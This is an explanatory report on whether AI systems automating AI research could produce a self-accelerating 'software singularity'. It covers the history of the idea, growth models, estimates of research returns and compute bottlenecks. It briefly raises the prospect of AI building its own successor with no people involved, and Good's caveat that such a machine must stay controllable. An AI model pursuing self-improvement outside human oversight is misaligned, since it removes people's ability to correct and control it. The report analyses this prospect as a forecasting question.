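# Could a software singularity arrive within years? Self-accelerating AI research and how to judge forecasts of it

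## What would a software singularity be?

A software singularity is a hypothetical period of very fast AI progress driven by better software alone. AI systems find better ways to build AI, the resulting systems do the same work better or more cheaply, and progress keeps accelerating without additional computer chips. Many researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers an acceleration that would fit years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude. The co-authors judge that the productivity gains from AI inside such companies are still too small to set off an explosion, though the newest systems are probably getting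 close.

### From Good's machine to the AI companies

The argument usually starts with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He added that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

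Good had hardware in mind as well as software. He wrote that a machine could improve itself "by acquiring new equipment", and he expected the first such machine to need hardware with a very large number of parts working at once. He also thought the explosion would start only once a machine was better than everyone at everything. The present debate starts at an earlier point, with AI that is good at one job, AI research.

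The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". A machine may be able to design a better one, but each further step may be harder than the last. Good more or less assumed that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers named this premise the "proportionality thesis" in 2010, and Tom Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of the field's vocabulary, includes it. Much of the later argument is about whether the thesis is true.

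The word "singularity" entered the discussion mainly through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. John von Neumann had used it earlier, but apparently to describe ordinary technical progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge treated the creation of superhuman intelligence as the singularity's essential feature, and he expected it to be technologically possible within thirty years.

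Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, coined, or at least popularized, the phrase "recursive self-improvement". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces it to his writings of 2001 and 2008. Yudkowsky imagined a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. According to a LessWrong summary of his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he held that a process good at improving other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or run away ("FOOM"), and that progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. He debated the matter with the economist Robin Hanson, and the institute published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

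People and AI systems now share the work of building AI, and so far progress has been rapid but largely steady, which is neither flatline nor FOOM. This does not refute Yudkowsky, whose claim was about a fully self-improving process. But a choice between flatline and FOOM does little to explain the long stage in which AI research is only partly automated.

Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) surveyed programs that improve themselves and the computational limits on them. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote of a "software intelligence explosion", and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of a "software-only singularity". Self-improvement had earlier meant one program editing its own code, but these four writers had in mind a whole company, with its chips, staff and many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), building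 the next model.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that such a "self" can improve itself. Agents that run on the same trained model lack variety, and Salvaggio compares a closed loop of them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The comparison fits best when the loop takes in nothing from outside. An AI company's loop does receive outside correction, because experiments can fail and people can intervene. It is unclear how much of that correction AI could come to supply.

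### Three claims that people run together

News about AI companies often slides from one claim to a much larger one. It helps to give each its own name.

The coding claim is that AI writes nearly all the code. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this the "coding singularity" in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He wrote in May 2026 that the vast majority of people he meets at the leading labs now code entirely through AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

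The research claim is that AI does all AI research, including deciding which experiments are worth running, interpreting the results and giving up on ideas that fail. Clark thinks AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but he leaves open how much of the research it can take over. His forecast is about research. He sees a 60% or better chance that, by the end of 2028, a system will exist that could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved.

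Measurements show that the two claims are still far apart. Anthropic's AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. That share was up from 1% in March but still far below the share of code. OpenAI described a similar division of labour in September. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

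The acceleration claim is that progress then keeps speeding up by itself. This can be false even if the coding claim is true. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with five spent writing code and five spent choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI does all the coding instantly, the project takes five weeks and the lab works twice as fast. A better coding model can't shorten the next project, because there is no coding time left to save. The lab would keep speeding up only if each new model also reduced the time spent on the rest of the work.

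Even if AI could do all AI research, an explosion might not follow. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection to Good, who thought machines that design machines would be enough. Progress at a fully automated lab would slow down if ideas became harder to find faster than better AI added research labour. Researchers call the balance between these two effects the returns to research effort, and it determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, as long as nothing else limits it.

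Acceleration also does not strictly need full automation. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, human labour has to stay constant, but it can be above zero. A lab could in principle keep the same few hundred people choosing directions while its AI improved quickly enough for progress to speed up. *When AI builds itself* describes a future close to this, in which efficiency gains compound and people continue to set research directions and judge results. Evidence for one of the three claims therefore has to be weighed again before it counts for another, because the claims do not build on one another in order.

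### Where AI progress comes from

A model's abilities depend on its data, on the computing power used to train it, called training compute, and on how well the training methods use that power. Researchers measure this last factor as algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a model needs less training compute to reach a given level of ability. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 per year.

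Hardware has contributed at least as much as software. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, by an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues quote, while a common estimate for algorithmic efficiency is a tripling each year. If the two simply multiply, the effective computing power behind new models has grown twelve- to fifteenfold a year. If training compute stopped growing, only the tripling would remain, and software would have to make a year of its present progress in about five months to maintain the overall pace. Other estimates put algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year, in which case it would have to do so in a little over seven months. The calculation is crude, because some past gains in algorithms may have depended on growing compute, but it gives an idea of how much automated research would have to speed up software progress before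 anyone noticed an overall acceleration.

Chips also matter before the final training run, because researchers test ideas on smaller runs. The computing power for these tests, called experiment compute, makes up most of a lab's research compute. By one estimate, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. A software singularity would have to rely on the experiment compute already in place.

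Data is harder to classify. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a separate input, whereas Chan and colleagues count better data among software advances, along with algorithms, code and research processes. Counting data as software makes sense when AI systems can produce it themselves, as with practice problems in mathematics or programming whose answers a computer can check. It makes less sense in biology, where new data may have to come from slow and costly work in the physical world.

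Chan and colleagues give two reasons why so many researchers single out software. First, AI systems are improving quickly at the kind of work that produces software advances. Second, the loop is short, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

Erdil and Barnett's account of the software-only singularity, which Cunningham quotes, describes how AI research could accelerate itself without new chips. AI researchers running on a lab's existing machines might find a method that halves the computing power each of them needs. The lab could then run twice as many of them on the same machines, and they would look for further savings. Older technologies have also helped to improve themselves, as when better chips run better chip-design tools, but people remained essential at every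 step. AI can do a growing share of the work needed to improve it.

### Rival definitions

Well-informed people may disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has already begun only because they define the phrase differently. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do and employs Cunningham, sorted the definitions in a note on the economists' paper. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk apply the term whenever a model's abilities help to make better models. Lambert, another writer on AI, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* requires full autonomy, meaning that a system designs and develops its own successor.

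Recursive self-improvement has long been happening under the loosest of these definitions, which, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, would cover almost any technology in history. It has not yet happened under Anthropic's definition ("We are not there yet"). Clark, who co-wrote that piece, has since split the term into a "maximalist" version with autonomous successors and a "prosaic" one in which the productivity of AI labs compounds. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term broadly, for everything from slight help to full autonomy, including cases where the gains soon die out. METR's economists decided not to use it as a technical term.

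Ord's broad usage is the most practical, provided the degree of autonomy is clear each time. The rest of this report uses the terms as defined below.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems contribute to the making of better AI systems, to any degree |
| Full automation of AI research | AI can do everything that the human researchers and engineers at an AI company do, at no greater cost |
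| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stay fixed |
| Intelligence explosion | AI drives an acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less, through software, hardware or both |
| Software singularity, or software intelligence explosion | Self-sustaining, very fast AI progress from software improvements alone |

The second row requires full automation to come "at no greater cost", which makes it a stricter standard than "adequacy". The forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses that term, in an essay that Cunningham's survey includes, for the moment when machines can just barely keep a field going without people. An AI that built its successor slowly and at ruinous expense would reach adequacy and arguably fulfil Clark's forecast, but it would not amount to full automation. Because the definition says "can", it could be met even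 if a company kept its researchers because of regulation or slowness to change.

"Intelligence explosion" needs the most care, because Cunningham and colleagues define it more strictly, as abilities going to infinity in finite time. "Singularity" has the same meaning in mathematics, where the curve climbs towards a vertical line on the graph. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this literally. Something would stop the real process first, as crowding stops a growing population, and the curve would level off. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than every exponential and still never reach infinity in finite time. On the looser definition in the table, a burst of progress that ends in a plateau still counts as an intelligence explosion if it is fast enough.

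## When would AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

Even at a fully automated lab, progress would keep accelerating only if better AI added research labour faster than ideas became harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, examines these competing effects.

### More researchers on the same chips

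Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run a great many copies. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips behind a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues also estimated millions, using a different method. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and AI agents produced about 500,000 tokens each on research tasks with a limit of eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. With a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands.

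The estimate assumes that AI with expert-level research ability will cost about as much to run as today's AI, but it may cost much more at first. Forethought notes that if a system needs thousands of seconds of processing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Gains in efficiency would then lower the cost.

A huge workforce would speed up research, but research keeps accelerating only if each improvement takes less time than the last. Forethought illustrates this with a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computing power each researcher needs. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, four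 researchers then need four and a half months to write the next 18, and progress slows down.

If the second doubling takes only three papers, it is still harder than the first, but two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps growing by half, each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The workforce doubles each time, so progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the last.

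### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues express the same contest in an equation that economists use to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the software, which researchers usually measure as algorithmic efficiency.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or automated, with an adjustment for how good they are.
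- λ (lambda) is the effect of extra labour. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress in the same time. Below 1 they make less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work or can't divide it up.
- β (beta) is the rate at which improvements get harder to find. With β = 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. With β = 1 it adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

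The equation leaves out compute and data. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of software, E^λ / A^β, where the numerator represents labour and the denominator represents difficulty. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. To keep the growth rate steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so one doubling of labour sustains λ/β doublings of software. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

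Full automation makes E depend on A. If better software halves the computing power that each automated researcher needs, the lab can run twice as many, so E = kA, where k is a constant. If better software instead makes training more efficient, the researchers become more capable but their number doesn't grow. E = kA still holds if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which Chan and colleagues call a potentially questionable assumption.

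Substituting kA for E makes the growth rate k^λ × A^(λ−β). Whether that rate rises or falls as software improves depends only on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. If they are equal, software grows exponentially at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Since β is positive, the condition for acceleration is equivalent to r = λ/β > 1.

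Ideas can get harder to find even when r is above 1. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that r was about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for the chips used in AI. This means that each time cumulative spending on hardware research doubled, the price of computing halved about five to seven times. Those figures may be too high, because chipmakers also cut costs through experience and larger factories. Yet chips still became harder to improve, and it took ever more researchers to keep up the pace.

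### Two worked cases

To see how fast progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues start from recent estimates that software alone doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages across three fields of AI research. The exponent λ − β is then 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then the lab would need only about five weeks to make the progress that now takes a year.

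If λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0 instead, r is 0.7 and the exponent is −0.3, so each doubling takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the last. The same nine doublings take 107 months, or about nine years, and by the end software improves at about 15% of its original pace.

| Doubling of software quality | Months it takes with λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | Months it takes with λ = 0.7, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
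| 3rd | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 15.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 23.7 |
| All nine | 17 | 107 |

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues treat this as a point where the equation breaks down, because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and hardware speed is limited.

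The 17-month figure is also more sensitive to the assumed exponents than the condition r > 1 is. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference λ − β. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but increases the time for a tenfold acceleration from 17 months to about 32. The value λ = 1.40 is itself hard to defend, since it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describe exponents above 1 as unrealistic. They say that there is too little data to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable.

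Both cases begin at today's pace, but full automation would probably speed up progress immediately. Forethought guesses that the doubling time might fall from about six months to a month or two. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, even as progress slowed. A burst of rapid progress just after automation would therefore be weak evidence that r is above 1.

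### Estimating r from the past

Nobody has observed r under full automation, so researchers estimate it from history by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the human effort behind it grew. If software doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r would be about 1.5.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated r for computer vision, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers in the field. Its middle estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought gives this estimate more weight than Epoch's results for older or more distant kinds of software, which run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. A cruder comparison for algorithms in general would put r at around 4, because their efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year while the number of American programmers and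 computer science graduates grew by about 7%.

Forethought then adjusts the estimate of r upwards, because training efficiency leaves out much of what developers gain after training, for example through fine-tuning and better tools, and does not fully capture new abilities. Correcting for either omission might as much as double r, and the report's best guess becomes a range of 1 to 4. These adjustments are informed guesses, but they change r by more than the gap between 1.4 and the threshold. Eth and Davidson also warn that r may be significantly lower when hardware is held fixed, which is the case that matters for a software singularity.

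Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Their central estimates of r for the three fields are between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest is for language models, the field most relevant to the question, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both include values on either side of the threshold. One runs from 0.73 to 2.09 and the other from 0.38 to 2.71. The r of 0.7 in the slow case above is inside the wider interval and just below the narrower one.

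The interval for language models covers only the uncertainty that would remain if the data measured the right things, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. The interval therefore doesn't make it nearly certain that r is above 1.

Counts of papers or authors are a poor measure of research labour. People who train models at a company may publish nothing, and researchers borrow ideas from other fields. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses "residual connections", which came largely from work on computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort behind it. Counting every related field would include much irrelevant work. The missing effort can make the estimate of r too high or too low, depending on how fast it grew compared with the counted effort. If it grew more slowly, the true r is higher than the estimate. Ho and Whitfill think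 this is plausible for measures that cover only AI companies, since universities have probably added people and chips more slowly.

For output, the researchers had only a single average rate of progress for each field, with no year-by-year record of software quality, so they had to assume that progress was steady. They doubt that the evidence for this is strong. Progress may have accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

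Growing compute causes a more worrying bias because it pushes estimates of r in one direction, upward. Labs also gained far more computing power each year while software improved, and some of the gains that researchers credit to better ideas may have depended on it. The transformer, for example, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower than the historical figures if compute stops growing.

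Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case of this, in which better algorithms raise ability only while a lab has enough training compute to exploit them. Ability would then level off once compute stopped growing, however good the algorithms became. They also give the best counterargument, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because that was where the money was going, and a lab with fixed compute would have a strong reason to look for a different kind. We can't tell from historical data how well that search would go.

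To avoid relying on publication counts, Ho and Whitfill used figures from OpenAI since late 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight in research effort, in line with its share of spending, and estimated r at about 0.96. If research needs compute and labour in those proportions, holding compute fixed cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value, and all of them fall below 1.

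Some of what the estimates leave out would strengthen the case for explosive growth. They measure how efficiently AI is trained, but the number of automated researchers depends more directly on how efficiently it runs. They also treat smarter researchers as equivalent to more researchers, although many mediocre researchers may never do what one exceptional researcher can. A lab might therefore gain more from smarter AI than E = kA implies. Ho and Whitfill add, however, that if software quality means intelligence rather than efficiency, it has plausibly grown much more slowly, and r would be lower. The historical record makes an r above 1 a serious possibility under full automation, but it can't show whether r would exceed 1 in a lab whose compute has stopped growing.

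### The strength of the loop today

The growth equation describes a lab that has already automated everything. Cunningham and colleagues wanted a condition they could apply before then, so they examined each link in the feedback loop separately. Better algorithms raise AI capabilities, and better capabilities raise the rate at which the lab improves its algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

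The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities. Suppose that 1% better algorithms raise capabilities by 0.5%, and that 1% more capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.8%. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Adding the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which is 1 − β in the growth equation, gives the total. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a total above 1. One low elasticity can keep the total too low however high the others are, so very capable AI need not mean a strong loop. Under full automation with E = kA, the strength of the loop is λ, and the condition again becomes λ > β.

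To put numbers on this they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model ability that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They rearranged the condition as three factors whose product has to exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs, compute included. They take efficiency, research staff and chips all to triple each year, so the return is about 1.
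- The response of ability to efficiency comes from the observed relation between ECI scores and training compute. Its value is about 6.5, which means that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- The response of research effort to ability is the missing number, for which they found almost no evidence.

For the product to exceed 1, the missing number, the gain in research productivity per ECI point, has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. With a return to research of 1, each doubling of software has to double research effort just to maintain the pace. A doubling spread over 4.5 points is roughly 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

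Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift in a survey the company published in April 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and making people faster raises research output by less than that, because labour is only one of the inputs. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would give only about 4% a point.

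But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, the return over those nine would have been about 15%.

The threshold could also move. By the highest estimate they cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. That would raise the return to research to about 2 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research inputs may also be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs grow faster and progress doesn't, the return to research falls and the threshold rises. Their conclusion that the loop is still too weak is reasonable given how thin the data is, but the tenfold estimate is plausible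 and would reverse it.

Their model can also include other loops. Research that makes AI cheaper to run adds automated researchers even if models get no smarter, and this could push a lab past the threshold when the main loop alone is too weak. So far this extra loop looks weak. METR set AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but more or less stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human labour kept producing improvements for longer.

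### Why partial automation can fall short

Suppose AI supplies part of the research effort and a fixed number of people supply the rest, so that 1% more AI labour raises total effort by s%. Full automation means s = 1. In the growth equation, E rises with A^s, so progress accelerates if r × s > 1. With the values from the fast case, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, s must be above about 0.72. Under full automation, these values make progress ten times faster in 17 months. If AI does half the work (s = 0.5), the exponent falls from 0.39 to −0.31 and progress slows, with each doubling taking 24% longer than the last.

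This calculation assumes that AI's share stays constant, which favors acceleration. In many projects the share shrinks as AI gets faster, because the tasks left to people take up more and more of the time. Suppose that AI takes over the coding in the earlier example of a ten-week project, and at first needs the same five weeks that people did. Doubling the AI's speed raises output by a third, the next doubling by 20% and the one after that by 11%. Output can't rise beyond double its original level, because the rest of the project still takes people five weeks.

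A lab can escape this limit by giving AI new kinds of work. Forethought points out that if AI could do 95% of research tasks, people could concentrate on the remaining 5%, giving them 20 times as much effort as before. The lab would speed up considerably, and it could keep accelerating as long as AI took over more tasks quickly enough. If AI stopped taking over tasks while people still had to do some essential ones, the gains from automation would run out. Partial automation can therefore cause a temporary acceleration whose first few years may look the same as those of a self-sustaining one.

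Even where AI needs no human help, it may improve only part of the software. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary processes, each using half the computing power. If AI makes one process need only a tenth as much, the total falls by 45%. Further improvements to that process can never cut the original total by more than half. They expect such "growth spurts" wherever AI is much better at some kinds of improvement than at others, and it will probably be better at those whose results are easy to check. AI might also improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, which is all the loop needs, without improving as quickly at most of the work that people pay for.

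Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also distinguishes AI's ability from what a lab gets out of it. His model includes the fraction of a potential gain that survives evaluation, training and deployment and reaches the next system. Removing people from the process does not automatically strengthen the loop, because this fraction can be higher in a lab where people check everything efficiently than in a highly autonomous lab whose results often fail when tested.

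Burtsev's threshold has much the same form as that of Cunningham and colleagues. He divides the feedback from better AI by the rate at which problems get harder, and gains grow from one development cycle to the next when the result is above 1. In the simplest case, with full automation and no losses, the result equals r. Labs can also cross the threshold together when none could alone. If two labs would each score 0.7 on their own, and each also gets feedback worth 0.4 from the other's published ideas and tools, the pair scores 1.1.

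The threshold does not correspond to any particular level of ability, so no benchmark score shows that a lab has crossed it. Rapid progress does not show this either, because in Burtsev's basic model, more money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing the ratio that determines whether gains amplify. If a lab had only just crossed the threshold, its gains would at first amplify so slowly that the change would be hard to distinguish from ordinary acceleration.

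## What could slow or stop the feedback?

The growth equation leaves out chips and data, and it assumes that extra researchers are useful no matter how many a lab already has. Each simplification hides a possible obstacle. The most debated obstacle is limited computing power for experiments. However many AI researchers a fully automated lab ran, they would have to share the chips used to test their ideas.

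### Can thinking replace experiments?

Researchers seldom know in advance whether a change to a model will help, so they test it by training a model with it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) describes the objection that follows from this, then argues against it. According to the objection, once a lab is making the best possible use of its experiments, adding researchers can't speed up its progress. Ideas also get harder to find, so each discovery takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows if the number of chips is fixed.

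The objection depends on whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. Labour and compute are perfect complements if every discovery takes one researcher and one experiment. The lab then makes 100 discoveries a month, and 900 more researchers add nothing. Labour and compute are perfect substitutes if one researcher's month of careful thought produces a discovery just as an experiment does. The lab then makes 200 discoveries a month, and 900 more researchers raise that to 1,100.

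Most real work falls somewhere in between. Economists often describe it with this formula:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is compute and L is labour, all set to 1 today. The equal weights are Davidson's simplifying assumption. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ) while compute stays at 1. For ρ = −0.2, that limit is 32. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

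| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

According to Forethought, estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Skeptics of a software explosion have cited a study of American manufacturing that found σ = 0.7, which would put the cap at about six times today's pace. Even a high cap would eventually end the acceleration, because ideas would keep getting harder to find after the pace stopped rising.

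### Opposite answers from the same companies

Factories are a poor guide to AI research, so *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on AI companies. Its 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, and σ measures how strongly it responds. The companies bought so much more that Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. If that estimate is right, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an explosion.

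They then counted compute in near-frontier experiments, meaning test runs close in size to the largest models. Models grew so quickly that one such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and labor are perfect complements.

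The gap comes from one assumption about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. Cheap compute has made experiments plentiful if small ones are still as informative as ever, but experiments have become scarcer if researchers have to test ideas at nearly full size.

The value of σ strongly affects whether a software singularity is possible. If σ is above 1, the condition for acceleration is still λ > β. If σ equals 1, only labour's share of λ counts, which is why Ho and Whitfill cut their estimates of r to a third. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a human team of constant size could then set off an explosion by itself.

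There is some reason to prefer the second estimate. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should have left σ roughly unchanged, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. However, the data behind the second estimate are weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, so the estimate depends largely on changes in headcount. The ratio itself may be wrong, since by the estimate given earlier, OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. An incorrect ratio would not distort the estimate if it were off by the same factor every year, but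 nobody outside the companies knows whether it was. The figure of −0.10 therefore shows little more than that a severe bottleneck is plausible.

### Getting more from the same chips

Forethought's simplest reply is that experiments come to need less compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can train two models of a given ability with the compute it once needed for one, so the number of experiments rises along with the number of researchers. A sceptic can answer that labs need to test ideas near the frontier, and that better algorithms don't allow more of those tests because they increase what research compute and training compute can do by the same factor, leaving the ratio between them unchanged.

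Davidson's best argument against this is historical. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so those chips could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. That is hard to reconcile with labour and experiments being perfect complements. It doesn't show that labour can substitute for experiments indefinitely, since the number of researchers was also growing, and the larger training runs may have produced some of the progress.

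Labs can also extrapolate from small runs. If results from models a thousandth of the full size carry over, a lab can run 1,000 experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving of this kind doesn't change the condition for acceleration. The saving would have to keep growing, with AI learning to predict large models' behaviour from ever smaller tests.

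Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and cite two studies of scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's performance improves with its size and training data. But these studies also show how extrapolation can fail. The 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues led developers to increase model size too much and data too little as compute grew. The 2022 study, known as Chinchilla, corrected this mistake. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues report in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that small test runs were one cause of it. Within the range that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, the two studies' ways of balancing model size and data performed about equally well. At the scale of leading models in 2023, the older method would have needed 3.7 times as much compute to match the newer one.

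Better choice of experiments may help more. Abundant labour could produce better ideas, design sharper tests and stop hopeless runs early. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a lab would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. Studies of factories miss this effect because they measure the number of workers but not their ability. Eight guesses are thin evidence, though, and they don't show whether AI can choose experiments that well. The gain also has a limit. If one experiment in ten is now worth running, perfect choice would make experiments at most ten times as productive.

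Davidson adds that a lab needs only one good way around the bottleneck, such as better tools for existing models, and that industries usually reorganise when one input becomes abundant. Bottlenecks appear weaker in estimates over long periods because industries have time to reorganise. He suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise a lab's research in days or weeks, but this is conjecture.

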